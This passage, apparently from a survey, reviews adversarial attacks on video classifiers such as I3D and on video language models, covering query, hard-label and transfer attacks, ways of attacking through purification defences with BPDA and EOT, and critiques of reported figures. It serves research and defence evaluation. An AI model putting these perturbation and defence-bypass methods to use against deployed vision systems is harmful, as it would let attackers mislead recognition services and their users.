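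### GEO-TRAP: one noise frame for the whole clip

GEO-TRAP, which Li and colleagues published two years after V-BAD, needs no image classifiers. The attacker draws one frame of random noise and copies it for every frame of the clip. Three random numbers per frame set how much to scale the copy and how far to shift it horizontally and vertically. For 16 frames at 224×224 pixels, this reduces the search from 2.4 million random numbers to 150,528 for the noise frame plus 48 for the scaling and shifts.

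GEO-TRAP uses only two queries per step. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient, adds the new noise clip to it for one query and subtracts the clip for the other, and adjusts the estimate according to which version had the lower loss. It then changes the video by one small step. An untargeted attack on I3D, which uses 4,887 queries, therefore takes more than 2,000 rough steps, while V-BAD takes 76 steps that are each more precise. GEO-TRAP also receives more information in this setting, because its loss uses the probabilities of the two most likely labels and V-BAD's uses only that of the top one.

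The fairest comparison is with the motion-excited sampler, a 2020 attack by Hu Zhang and colleagues that moves its noise along the optical flow of the original video. Li and colleagues ran both attacks on the same I3D, with the same 16-frame UCF-101 clips and values of ε on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack goal | ε | Motion-excited sampler: queries (success rate) | GEO-TRAP: queries (success rate) |
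|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 8 | 9,242 (92.0%) | 6,647 (97.0%) |
| Untargeted | 10 | 7,400 (94.4%) | 4,887 (97.4%) |
| Untargeted | 16 | 4,437 (96.0%) | 2,643 (98.0%) |
| Targeted | 8 | 107,304 (51.1%) | 91,773 (59.3%) |
| Targeted | 10 | 96,498 (59.6%) | 76,708 (74.6%) |
| Targeted | 16 | 70,707 (75.0%) | 44,400 (86.0%) |

GEO-TRAP did better in every row of the table. Doubling the budget ε from 8 to 16 cut its queries by at least half, so a difference in ε between two studies can easily affect the results more than a difference in attack.

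These averages for GEO-TRAP include failed attacks, while V-BAD's do not. If every failed attack used its full limit of 60,000 queries (untargeted) or 200,000 (targeted), the successful untargeted attacks at ε = 10 took about 3,400 queries on average and the successful targeted ones about 35,000. V-BAD's averages were 3,642 and 60,687. However, V-BAD's targeted attacks had a limit of 300,000 queries and succeeded on 98% of videos, so their average includes hard videos on which GEO-TRAP gave up. These averages are therefore not enough to tell which attack is better.

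The average number of queries an attack needs also varies from run to run. Li and colleagues repeated one targeted attack on I3D five times, on Jester with ε = 16, and GEO-TRAP's average ranged from 5,758 to 11,782 queries. The motion-excited sampler needed at least 20,290, so GEO-TRAP's lead is clear despite this variation. A gap of 20% or 30% between attacks that were each run only once could be due to chance.

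Li and colleagues credit GEO-TRAP's success to noise that changes over time in an orderly way and so disrupts the motion in the video. Their test of different movements complicates that explanation. Untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101 took 9,078 queries when the noise only shifted, 3,755 when it only changed size, and 4,887 when it did both. Shifting was less effective than changing size, even though it is the more obvious kind of motion. Shrinking the noise frame leaves part of the picture unperturbed, so some of the benefit of changing size may come from searching a smaller area.

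### When the victim returns only a label

Many commercial services return a label without a probability, so a small change to the input gives the attacker no signal unless it changes the label. Attacks in this setting, called hard-label attacks, usually work from the decision boundary, where the victim model switches from one label to another.

*TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) reduced the number of unknowns much further than V-BAD or GEO-TRAP. Its perturbation is the product of four lists of numbers, one each for the columns, rows, colours and frames. If the numbers for a given pixel are 2, 3, 1 and −1, its value changes by −6. For a 16-frame clip at 112×112 pixels, the lists have 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers, compared with 602,112 if every value in the clip had its own. Every frame gets the same pattern, and only its strength and sign change over time.

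The attack searches for the list values that change the label with the smallest overall strength. On C3D, Haghjooei and Rezghi report an average of 22 queries per video and success rates of 98.1% on UCF-101 and 99.2% on HMDB-51. They report 71,481 queries for V-BAD on the same UCF-101 clips. They did not attack I3D.

Twenty-two queries allow little searching. Finding the required strength along one direction to within 1% takes about seven yes-or-no queries, and a single update of the four lists needs five such measurements, or about 35 queries. Most of the reported success must therefore come from the starting direction. The attacker can take this direction from the dominant patterns of the video and scale it up until the label changes.

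Fooling a classifier with few queries is easy if the perturbation may be large, and TenAd sets no fixed limit on its size. The size is also hard to establish. The average change for UCF-101 is listed as 68.64 in one column and 4.29 in another, which differ by a factor of 16, the number of frames. Haghjooei and Rezghi argue that such averages are a poor measure of what people notice. They give the example of adding 256 to every pixel value, which makes the classifier wrong although the frames look almost the same. But pixel values in 8-bit video stop at 255, and a program that stores the sum in 8 bits wraps it round to the original value. The frames would then look unchanged even though the classifier had received values that the video file cannot hold. If something like this happened in the main experiments, the 22-query result would not carry over to a real service. Anyone reproducing TenAd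 can check for this by saving the attacked video as an ordinary file and classifying it again.

TenAd's comparison table also overstates the size of V-BAD's search. The table lists 602,112 unknowns for V-BAD, one for every value in the clip, but V-BAD estimates one weight per patch, or 1,024 weights for 16 frames.

*Generating Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Video Recognition Models* (2026) describes a hard-label attack called DBA that keeps control of the perturbation's size. The attacker starts with a video that already has the desired wrong label and moves it towards the video to disguise. The procedure has three parts:

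1. Blend the two videos and use binary search to find the blend closest to the original that still gets the wrong label. If a pixel is 200 in one video and 40 in the other, a half-and-half blend makes it 120. If the wrong label holds, the next trial moves the pixel closer to 40.
2. Add many small random changes to this blend and query each version. Changes that keep the wrong label count as +1 and the others as −1, and the weighted average of the changes points away from the boundary.
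3. Take a step in that direction, which makes room to blend in more of the original, and start again.

The procedure resembles earlier hard-label attacks on images, but DBA takes larger steps at the start and reduces them as the number of queries grows. With a limit of 400,000 queries, the success rate was 96% with the new step sizes and 6% without them. If a step lands on the wrong side of the boundary, DBA tries other step sizes at random, which cut the queries needed for recovery from 125 to 12.

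DBA counts as successful only if the mean squared change is at most 25, an average change of about 5 levels if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 255. With a limit of 30,000 queries, its success rate on C3D and TSN was 1.6 to 4.3 times that of STDE, an earlier hard-label attack. V-BAD failed on C3D under these conditions, but its own budget of 12.75 levels allows a mean squared change of up to 163, and its targeted attacks on I3D took more than 30,000 queries on every dataset. DBA is therefore better at making small changes with few queries, but the comparison did not test it under V-BAD's limits. No I3D figures exist for DBA.

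### I2V: fooling video models with an image model

Query attacks submit many near-identical videos, which a service can look for. Transfer attacks don't produce this pattern, and the simplest kind doesn't require a video model.

I2V ("image to video"), which Wei and colleagues described in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, feeds one frame at a time to an ImageNet classifier and reads the features from one of its middle layers. An optimiser then changes the frame's pixels to minimise the cosine similarity between the new features and the original ones. If the features change from [3, 4] to [4, −3], for example, the similarity falls from 1 to 0. After 60 steps, I2V reduces any pixel change larger than 16 levels to 16 and joins the frames into a video. It uses no labels, queries or information about how the frames relate to one another.

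Making the features perpendicular to the original ones can change the label. A classifier's last layer gives a label a high score when the features line up with that label's weights, and the perpendicular features no longer do. Attacking middle layers worked better than attacking early or late ones, and Wei and colleagues got stronger results by attacking the image models AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16 together.

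The I2V evaluation used one video per class, chosen so that all six victim models classified it correctly. The models took 32-frame clips at 224×224 pixels. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Victim | Kinetics-400: ResNet-101 only | Kinetics-400: four image models | UCF-101: ResNet-101 only | UCF-101: four image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, ResNet-50 | 64.5 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 76.2 |
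| Non-local, ResNet-101 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| SlowFast, ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| SlowFast, ResNet-101 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| TPN, ResNet-50 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| TPN, ResNet-101 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 61.4 | 52.5 |
| Average | 75.0 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 65.7 |

The 77.88% that later papers cite is the average for the four image models together. None of the victim models is a plain I3D. The most similar ones are the non-local networks, and on Kinetics the attack succeeded less often against them than against the other victims.

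As a baseline, Wei and colleagues adapted an image attack that reduces the variation in a frame's features. With the same ResNet-101, it averaged 41.4% on Kinetics. The main results do not include random noise with the same ε, so they do not show how much of the 41.4% or the 75.0% any strong disturbance would achieve. Random flicker succeeded often enough in the experiments by Pony and colleagues that this comparison matters.

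### Do the victims inherit the features?

Wei and colleagues attribute I2V's success to the similarity of features in image and video networks. They averaged each network's features over 400 Kinetics videos and found fairly high cosine similarities between image and video networks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because features that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, and two lists of non-negative numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For example, [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2] score 0.79. Wei and colleagues also chose the layer of each image network that gave the highest similarity.

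Their other experiments are more convincing. Perturbations they computed on a non-local network also changed the features of an ordinary ResNet-101 on the same frames. When they ran I2V, the non-local network's features moved away from their original values as the image model's did.

If video networks and image networks do have similar features, inflation could be one reason. It gives a video network an image network's filters, and some of what they detect may remain after training on Kinetics. The attacker's image network would then be closely related to the video network under attack. Another possible reason is that any convolutional network trained on natural images learns similar edge and texture filters, whatever its starting weights.

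Wei and colleagues write that they trained all six victims "from scratch" on Kinetics-400. Taken literally, this means the victims inherited no weights. But researchers also use the phrase when they train a network themselves instead of downloading it, and non-local networks are usually trained starting from ImageNet weights. Clean accuracies give only a hint. Their SlowFast with a ResNet-50 reached 76.7%, close to the 76.9% that PyTorchVideo lists for a version without pretraining. Their TPN with a ResNet-50 reached 78.9%, above both of MMAction2's TPN checkpoints (74.2% without ImageNet weights and 76.7% with them), so it remains unclear whether the TPN victims started from ImageNet weights.

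SlowFast provides the best evidence that I2V can work against video models that did not start from ImageNet weights. The SlowFast models' accuracy is consistent with training from random weights, and I2V still fooled them on 75% to 80% of Kinetics videos. The non-local networks are the most likely to have started from ImageNet weights, and they were the hardest to fool on Kinetics. On UCF-101, however, I2V did worst on average against SlowFast, as expected if starting from ImageNet weights makes a model easier to fool.

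Similar architectures did help in these experiments. All six victims have a ResNet base, and on Kinetics, ResNet-101 alone averaged 75.0%, while each of the other three image models averaged between 54% and 58%. An attacker who expects an Inception I3D might do better with an Inception classifier, though these experiments didn't include one.

I3D allows a cleaner test than any of these six networks because DeepMind published its RGB stream in two versions with the same layers, one trained from random weights and one from inflated Inception-v1 weights. Running I2V on videos that both versions classify correctly, with Inception-v1 as the substitute, would measure how much the inherited weights help the attack. V-BAD's results already suggest that they help, since patterns from ImageNet classifiers reduced the number of queries far more on the LSTM network, which uses an ImageNet-trained ResNet,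 than on I3D.

### Motion and temporal translation

I2V treats each video frame as a separate image, so it cannot target motion features. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* also compares it with transfer attacks that use a video network as the substitute. I2V with four image models beat most of these attacks when their substitute was a non-local network or SlowFast. It did worse on Kinetics when their substitute was TPN, which Wei and colleagues attribute to TPN capturing motion better. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (2023) tries to give image models some ability to capture motion. It adds extra inputs, called temporal tokens, to a pretrained image model and trains them to recognise actions, then attacks the combined model.

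A video substitute has its own weakness, because the attack may fit that network's habits too closely. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, tested whether video networks rely on the same frames. They ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics clips by importance for each of the six networks that I2V also attacks, for example by replacing a frame with zeros and recording how much the loss changed. They then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

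ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (T(T² − 1)),

where T is the number of frames and d the difference between a frame's two ranks. Rankings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 differ by one place on each of four frames, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1. The correlations between different networks were low. This fits the one-frame attacks by Hwang and colleagues, who found that I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN have different weak frames.

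Temporal translation makes the perturbation depend less on the frame positions to which the substitute is most sensitive. At each step, the attacker shifts the clip by every amount from −L to L frames, wrapping frames around at the ends, and computes the gradient for each copy. The attacker then shifts the gradients back into place and averages them. Suppose a substitute responds only to the frame in position 3 of a four-frame clip. The ordinary gradient is [0, 0, 1, 0]. With L = 1, the three shifted-back gradients fall on frames 2, 3 and 4, and their average is [0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓]. The perturbation now covers frames that another network may depend on. Each step requires 2L + 1 gradient computations instead of one.

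Wei and colleagues report average success rates of 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101. I2V's averages are higher, but I2V used four substitute models at once, and the two studies may differ in more than the attack. The comparison with TPN as the substitute suggests that the success rate depends heavily on which video network the attacker has.

A simpler test also shows overfitting to the substitute. In the supplement to the I2V paper, Wei (2022) reports that a single FGSM step usually transferred better between video networks than iterative attacks did, although iterative attacks are stronger on the substitute. He concludes that image transfer methods don't apply to video. This conclusion goes too far, because Kurakin and colleagues had already found the same pattern for images.

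Another way to reduce overfitting is to vary the content of the frames instead of their timing. Background mixup, a 2025 method, blends the video with background frames from other videos while it computes the perturbation on a substitute action-recognition model.

### One perturbation for any video and any victim

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each video. A universal perturbation that also transfers to the victim model would let an attacker prepare one pattern in advance and add it to live video without querying that model.

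Xie, Wang and colleagues proposed U3D, an attack that uses universal 3-dimensional perturbations. The attacker uses a public video model, such as C3D or I3D, to tune a few parameters of a function that generates noise over space and time. Because the noise comes from a formula, the attacker can produce it for clips of any length. The attacker can also query the victim model to refine the parameters, but this is optional.

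In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) compute a universal video perturbation using only images and an image model. Neighbouring frames of a real video look much alike, so the method chooses perturbation frames that make the image model's features differ as much as possible from one frame to the next. The perturbation therefore attacks the time dimension, which I2V does not target.

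Pony and colleagues did not test transfer to I3D because of a mismatch in clip length. A perturbation that works at any clip length avoids this problem. An attacker could compute it on a small network and add it unchanged to I3D's longer input, though it might not fool I3D.

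## Judging the results: defences and comparison with newer models

A strong white-box attack fools an undefended I3D on nearly every video. The two main defences researchers have tried are retraining the network on attacked videos and cleaning each video before classification. How well a defence seems to work depends heavily on whether the attacker took it into account.

### Adversarial training

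In adversarial training, researchers attack the network while it trains and teach it to label the attacked clips correctly. At each training step, PGD looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within the budget, and the optimiser then changes the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed clip. The goal is

min over θ of the average over videos of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

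This is slow, because a ten-step PGD attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every update of the weights.

Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, tested adversarial training on a 3D ResNeXt-101, a deep residual network with 3D filters. They pretrained it on Kinetics-700 and fine-tuned it on UCF-101. Without a defence, it classified 92.3% of clean videos correctly and about 2% of attacked ones. After adversarial training at ε = 8 with the strongest PGD attack they could find, its accuracy on attacked videos was between 9.39% and 20.5%, depending on the attack budget at test time, but its accuracy on clean videos fell to 28.8%.

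Training against weaker attacks generally worked better. With ε = 4, the network kept more clean accuracy and also resisted attacks of that size better. Kinfu and Vidal therefore proposed schemes that vary ε, for example by starting small and raising it during training.

These figures do account for the defence. Adversarial training changes only the weights, so an attacker who computes gradients on the retrained network is also attacking the defence.

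Kinfu and Vidal also found that PGD on video is very sensitive to its step size. The best step α grew linearly with the budget:

α ≈ 0.2 (ε + 1),

which gives 1.0 for ε = 4 and 1.8 for ε = 8. Much smaller steps made the attack very weak. Steps of 2ε or more all gave the same result, because each one pushes every pixel value to an edge of its allowed range. For comparison, the one-frame attack on I3D by Hwang and colleagues used a step of ε/30, or 0.27 for ε = 8. The formula comes from a different network with every frame under attack, so it may not fit I3D. But a researcher who reports that a model resists PGD should have tried several step sizes first.

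Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by using a single PGD step. The usual risk is that the network learns to resist one-step attacks but not longer ones. To reduce this risk, they split each training video into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, shift the detail by a few frames, and add the two back together. The detail no longer matches the frame it is added to, so the network has less reason to rely on it. They argue that adversarial noise is mostly in such detail. An extra loss term penalises the network when its predictions for the attacked and unattacked versions differ.

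On UCF-101 and HMDB-51, their networks averaged 41.05% accuracy against several strong attacks, 9.77 points more than OUDefend, an earlier defence that adds a restoration network. Training was also nearly 490% faster. However, the average is higher than the accuracy under the most damaging attack. Neither this study nor Kinfu and Vidal's included I3D.

### SecVid

Song and colleagues did test defences on I3D. Their own, SecVid, leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the video one frame at a time:

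1. A small convolutional network converts the frame into a representation with four times as many channels, in which most values are close to zero.
2. SecVid replaces each vector in this representation with the nearest of 1,024 typical vectors, which a clustering algorithm has found in advance.
3. A second network rebuilds the frame from the replaced vectors.

Training these parts takes about 7.5 hours for UCF-101 and needs only the classifier's clean training videos.

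The replacement step is meant to remove small perturbations, much as rounding does. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, a value of 113 becomes 112, and it still becomes 112 if an attacker raises it by 6 to 119. A value of 118 also becomes 112, but if the attacker raises it by 6 to 124, it becomes 128, so the rounding turns a change of 6 into a change of 16. An attacker who knows about the rounding can therefore concentrate on values near a threshold. SecVid works with vectors instead of single numbers, but its clusters also have borders, where a small change can move a vector from one cluster to another.

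Song and colleagues collected 3,911 attacked videos, 1,586 of them for I3D. The five attacks were U3D and the targeted and untargeted versions of GEO-TRAP and StyleFool. StyleFool starts by changing a video's colours and textures to imitate another image. The researchers kept only videos that the unprotected classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table shows how many of these each defence recovered for I3D on UCF-101. DiffPure is an image defence that cleans each frame with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise.

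| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacked videos recovered (range over five attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 49.8% to 64.9% |
| DiffPure | 82.9% | 53.6% to 68.1% |
| SecVid | 85.2% | 83.1% to 96.5% |

On HMDB-51, SecVid lowered I3D's clean accuracy from 62.5% to 60.3% and recovered between 83.0% and 94.4% of the attacked videos. The 83.0% figure, for untargeted StyleFool, appears as 100% in two other tables that should have the same settings. SecVid also raised I3D's processing time per UCF-101 video from 10.75 to 18.34 milliseconds, while DiffPure raised it to 463 milliseconds.

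The recovery rate leaves out videos that I3D misclassified from the start, so it differs from robust accuracy. If untargeted GEO-TRAP had fooled I3D on every UCF-101 video that I3D originally classified correctly, a recovery rate of 91.8% would mean a robust accuracy of about 0.876 × 0.918, or 80%.

In this study, adversarial training lowered I3D's clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with more than 60 for Kinfu and Vidal's ResNeXt. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues trained against weaker attacks. They also tested the retrained network only on videos made to fool the original I3D, and never computed an attack on the retrained weights.

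SecVid had the same advantage, because all five attacks targeted the unprotected classifier and didn't account for the cleaning step. Song and colleagues argue that SecVid would handle white-box attacks just as well, but they didn't test any, because the code for several was not public. In one test, which they call adaptive, they covered 5% of each frame with a square of random noise. SecVid recovered 89.3% of these videos for I3D on UCF-101 and 72.0% on HMDB-51, with 75 videos in each test. But random noise doesn't exploit how SecVid works, so the result is little evidence of how SecVid would perform against an attacker who does.

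### Attacking through the defence

If P is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the protected system computes f(P(x)). An attack on f alone does not account for P, so its perturbation may depend on fine detail that P removes. The defence then looks strong even if a slightly different perturbation of the same size would have defeated it.

The attacker can also compute gradients through P, but some defences make this difficult. The gradient of rounding, for example, is zero almost everywhere. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) avoids the problem by treating P as though it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the cleaned video and applies it to the uncleaned one, which is a fair approximation because the two versions look much alike. Against defences that use randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many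 runs, a technique called EOT (expectation over transformation).

*VideoPure* tests Temporal Shuffle, a defence that puts the frames in a random order before classification, so that a perturbation computed for the original order ends up on the wrong frames. The target models were a non-local network, which is an extended I3D, and SlowFast, both with a ResNet-50 base. The tests used ten-step PGD with ε = 4/255 on videos that both networks had classified correctly before the attack.

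| Victim and dataset | Accuracy without a defence | With Temporal Shuffle, attack ignores it | With Temporal Shuffle, attack uses BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 8.9% | 84.1% | 12.9% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 7.9% | 74.2% | 5.0% |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 5.0% | 86.0% | 6.0% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 4.0% | 80.0% | 4.0% |

The defence gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows about the shuffling. Reporting only the third column would have made the defence appear to solve most of the problem.

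### VideoPure

Diffusion purification adds enough noise to a video to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. DiffPure uses random noise. *VideoPure* describes a version for video that uses ModelScope, a text-to-video model.

The method compresses the video into a smaller internal representation, then adds noise over six steps. It uses noise predicted by the diffusion model instead of random noise, and copies the prediction for the first frame to every other frame. While removing the noise, it pushes each intermediate result away from the original input to get rid of the perturbation, and uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. The classifier labels the seven cleaned versions of the video that this produces, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

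The next table gives accuracy after cleaning, at ε = 4/255. The last two columns show the lowest accuracy across six attacks, two of which were not adapted to the defence.

| Victim and dataset | VideoPure, clean videos | VideoPure, PGD ignoring the defence | VideoPure, PGD with BPDA | VideoPure, lowest of six | DiffPure, lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% | 39.6% |
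| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 63.4% | 52.5% |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 91% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 66.0% | 44.0% |

The 100% accuracy in the first row suggests a problem with the attack, because the classifier did better on attacked videos than on clean ones. In all four rows, PGD also did less damage when it took the defence into account than when it ignored the defence. An attacker who knows about a defence can always choose to ignore it, so a well-run informed attack should do at least as much damage. Raising ε to 16 left accuracy under the informed attack at 100%, while accuracy under the attack that ignored the defence fell from 94.1% to 73.3%. Most likely, BPDA's gradients pointed in useless directions.

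That is partly intended, since the paper presents the voting and the intermediate optimisation as ways to trap the attacker's search. Kinfu and Vidal mention earlier image defences that gave a false sense of robustness because they worked by spoiling the gradient.

The lowest accuracy in each row matters most because it shows how well the defence holds up against the strongest attack tested. *VideoPure* emphasises averages over the six attacks. For the non-local network on UCF-101, the average is 85.9%, but the lowest value is 55.4%. Three of the four lowest values come from temporal translation, the shifting attack by Wei and colleagues, which was run without any knowledge of the defence. The lowest values are upper limits on the defence's robustness, because a better attack could reduce them. VideoPure still leads DiffPure in every row, by between 7 and 22 points.

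The paper also reports results for AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that adjust their own step sizes. VideoPure kept 73.3% accuracy, DiffPure 26.7% and Temporal Shuffle 3.3%. The test used only 30 videos because one component of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours per video. With so few videos, the 73.3% figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

I3D was not among the victim models. The non-local network is similar enough to I3D that purification would probably help I3D too, but confirming this would require attacks on I3D itself.

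### What VCR-Bench measures

Plinskiy and colleagues built VCR-Bench partly because such differences in method make published results hard to compare. The benchmark has 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences. They attack through every defence they can differentiate or approximate. The white-box budget is ε = 8/255, and the main experiments use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos.

The defence results agree with those for Temporal Shuffle above. Average accuracy across all the models under I-FGSM was 5.2% without a defence and 5.3% with shuffled frames. Rotating the video, the best of the six simple transformations in the table, raised accuracy only to 14.0%.

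The summary by model covers 19 networks. The table shows nine of them.

| Network | Main design | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | Convolution | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |
| C2D | Convolution | 66.93% | 69.21% | 20.61% |
| TSN | Convolution | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
| TSM | Convolution | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| TimeSformer | Transformer | 75.18% | 66.06% | 25.52% |
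| Video Swin | Transformer | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Transformer | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| UniFormerV2 | Transformer | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| TAdaFormer | Transformer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |

The attacks succeeded most often against R(2+1)D, the closest relative of I3D here, which also had the lowest robust accuracy of all 19 models. They succeeded least often against TAdaFormer. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate on clean videos, but the attacks still succeeded on more than two-thirds of the videos it had labelled correctly.

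R(2+1)D's last place partly reflects its low clean accuracy of 46.96%, which its robust accuracy can't exceed. With UniFormerV2's clean accuracy and the same attack success rate, it would have reached 20.0%. The 18-layer R(2+1)D that Tran and colleagues trained scored about ten points higher even on single clips, so the network was performing well below its usual level. The clean accuracies also have decimals, which a single run on 100 videos can't produce, so they must be averages over several runs. If some of those runs included a defence, it may have caused part of the loss in clean accuracy.

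The sample is also small, as the success rate for R(2+1)D is based on only the 47 or so videos it labelled correctly. This gives a margin of error of about 12 points for a single attack. The success rates for the next most vulnerable networks, AMD and ActionCLIP, were 72.55% and 72.38%, so R(2+1)D could rank as the most vulnerable by chance. The 27-point gap to TAdaFormer is probably too wide to be chance.

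Another problem is that each success rate in the summary averages very different attacks. Plinskiy and colleagues list seven attacks separately. Without a defence, five of them succeeded 87.5% to 93.0% of the time across all models, while the other two succeeded 9.6% and 12.6% of the time. One of those two, StAdv, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

The average can hide a network's weakness to strong attacks. Suppose the five strong attacks fool network A on 95% of videos and the two weak ones never do, while for network B the rates are 80% and 38%. Both networks average 68%, but an attacker would choose a strong attack, which would fool A more often.

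TAdaFormer's result may also depend on the 20-step limit for white-box attacks. Attacks on it ran for 18.86 steps on average and changed the videos more than attacks on any other network did. More steps, or a better step size, might narrow the gap.

The software supports I3D, but the summary gives no figure for it. Plinskiy and colleagues publish more detailed results for each attack on the project's leaderboard, which may include one. If it doesn't, a researcher can run I3D with the benchmark's own settings.

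### 3D convolution against transformers

VCR-Bench gives little evidence that transformers are harder to fool than convolutional networks. Averaged over its full summary, the attack success rate is 64.3% for the seven convolutional networks and 65.8% for the twelve transformers, counting hybrids as transformers. The transformers have higher robust accuracy (26.4% against 22.3%), but they also start from higher clean accuracy (77.1% against 61.6%). Most of the convolutional networks use 2D filters and combine the frames in some other way, so these averages are weak evidence about 3D networks like I3D.

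*Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* compares a 3D network with a transformer more directly. It uses a single FGSM step computed on Deit-T, a small image transformer, to attack a 3D ResNet and TimeSformer.

| Dataset | TimeSformer: clean, attacked | Accuracy lost | 3D ResNet: clean, attacked | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 75.6%, 57.8% | 24% | 60.5%, 23.3% | 61% |
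| UCF-101 | 90.6%, 75.1% | 17% | 79.9%, 25.7% | 68% |
| HMDB-51 | 59.1%, 32.9% | 44% | 45.4%, 9.8% | 78% |
| Something-Something V2 | 45.1%, 23.5% | 48% | 26.7%, 14.7% | 45% |

("Accuracy lost" is the drop as a share of clean accuracy.)

On the first three datasets, the 3D ResNet lost a much larger share of its accuracy than TimeSformer, even though the substitute was a transformer like TimeSformer. On Something-Something V2, whose labels depend more on movement, both models lost about the same share.

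This test can't separate resistance to attacks from resistance to noise in general. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) reports that transformers are also more robust than convolutional video networks to ordinary corruptions, which aren't optimised to cause errors. A transferred FGSM perturbation is rather crude, so part of TimeSformer's lead may come from this general resistance to noise. A stronger iterative attack, computed on the image transformer DINO with added temporal tokens, still cut TimeSformer's Kinetics accuracy from 75.6% to 35.8%.

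The two studies are compatible. Transformers may resist crude or transferred perturbations better than 3D convolutional networks do, but that advantage may shrink when the attacker has the victim model's gradients. I3D's failure under white-box attack is therefore good evidence that newer networks would also fail, but its failure rate under a transfer attack probably doesn't predict theirs.

### Video foundation models

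Many newer systems use a video foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of videos and reused for different tasks. If the model is public and widely used, an attacker can take it as a ready-made substitute for the target system.

*From Pretrain to Pain* describes such an attack, called TVA. The attacker has the public weights of VideoMAE, a transformer pretrained on video, but no access to the victim's task, training data or outputs. TVA changes the video so that VideoMAE's internal features move away from their original values. One part of its loss compares the features of clean and attacked frames. Another makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike, which is similar to the idea in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*.

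The victims were four systems that find actions in long videos and mark when they start and end. The usual score for this task is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. With ε = 8/255 and only four steps, TVA cut the systems' average score on the THUMOS14 dataset from about 50 to 1.23. Plain I-FGSM on VideoMAE's features already cut it to 10.98, so having the right weights accounted for much of the drop. Adding the frame comparison to I-FGSM lowered the score to 4.00. Adding only the term for neighbouring frames, which targets time directly, did little, lowering it to 9.90.

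Three of the four systems use VideoMAE unchanged as their first stage, so the attacker effectively has white-box access to most of each system. The fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes VideoMAE and was somewhat more robust, scoring 21.08 after plain I-FGSM and 4.07 after TVA. I3D has long served as a fixed first stage for the same task, so detectors that use its public checkpoint should have the same weakness, though this study didn't test one.

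Attackers have also targeted language models that answer questions about videos. Some of these models use public video or image encoders, so the attacker can again compute perturbations on the encoder alone. With the image encoder SigLIP as the substitute and ε = 16/255, TVA changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers on an action recognition task and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's.

*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about still images, as the substitute. Its attack changes both the image features and the features that link image to text. On the question-answering dataset MSVD-QA, the attack had an average success rate of 57.98% across four video language models. I2V, the image-to-video attack that Wei and colleagues designed for classifiers, averaged 35.80% on the same models. An attack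 designed for video classifiers therefore still works to some extent on these newer systems, though less well than one that also targets the link to text.

The victim models that Huang and colleagues attack take only some of a video's frames, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. An earlier attack that changed only selected frames averaged 17.31%, even though the attacker had the weights of one of the four victims. Huang and colleagues divide the video into short stretches, compute a perturbation for the first frame of each, and copy it to the rest, so that every frame the victim takes is perturbed. The I3D studies had to solve a similar problem. Hwang and colleagues attacked four frames in every 32, which worked only because they knew where I3D's weak frames fell.

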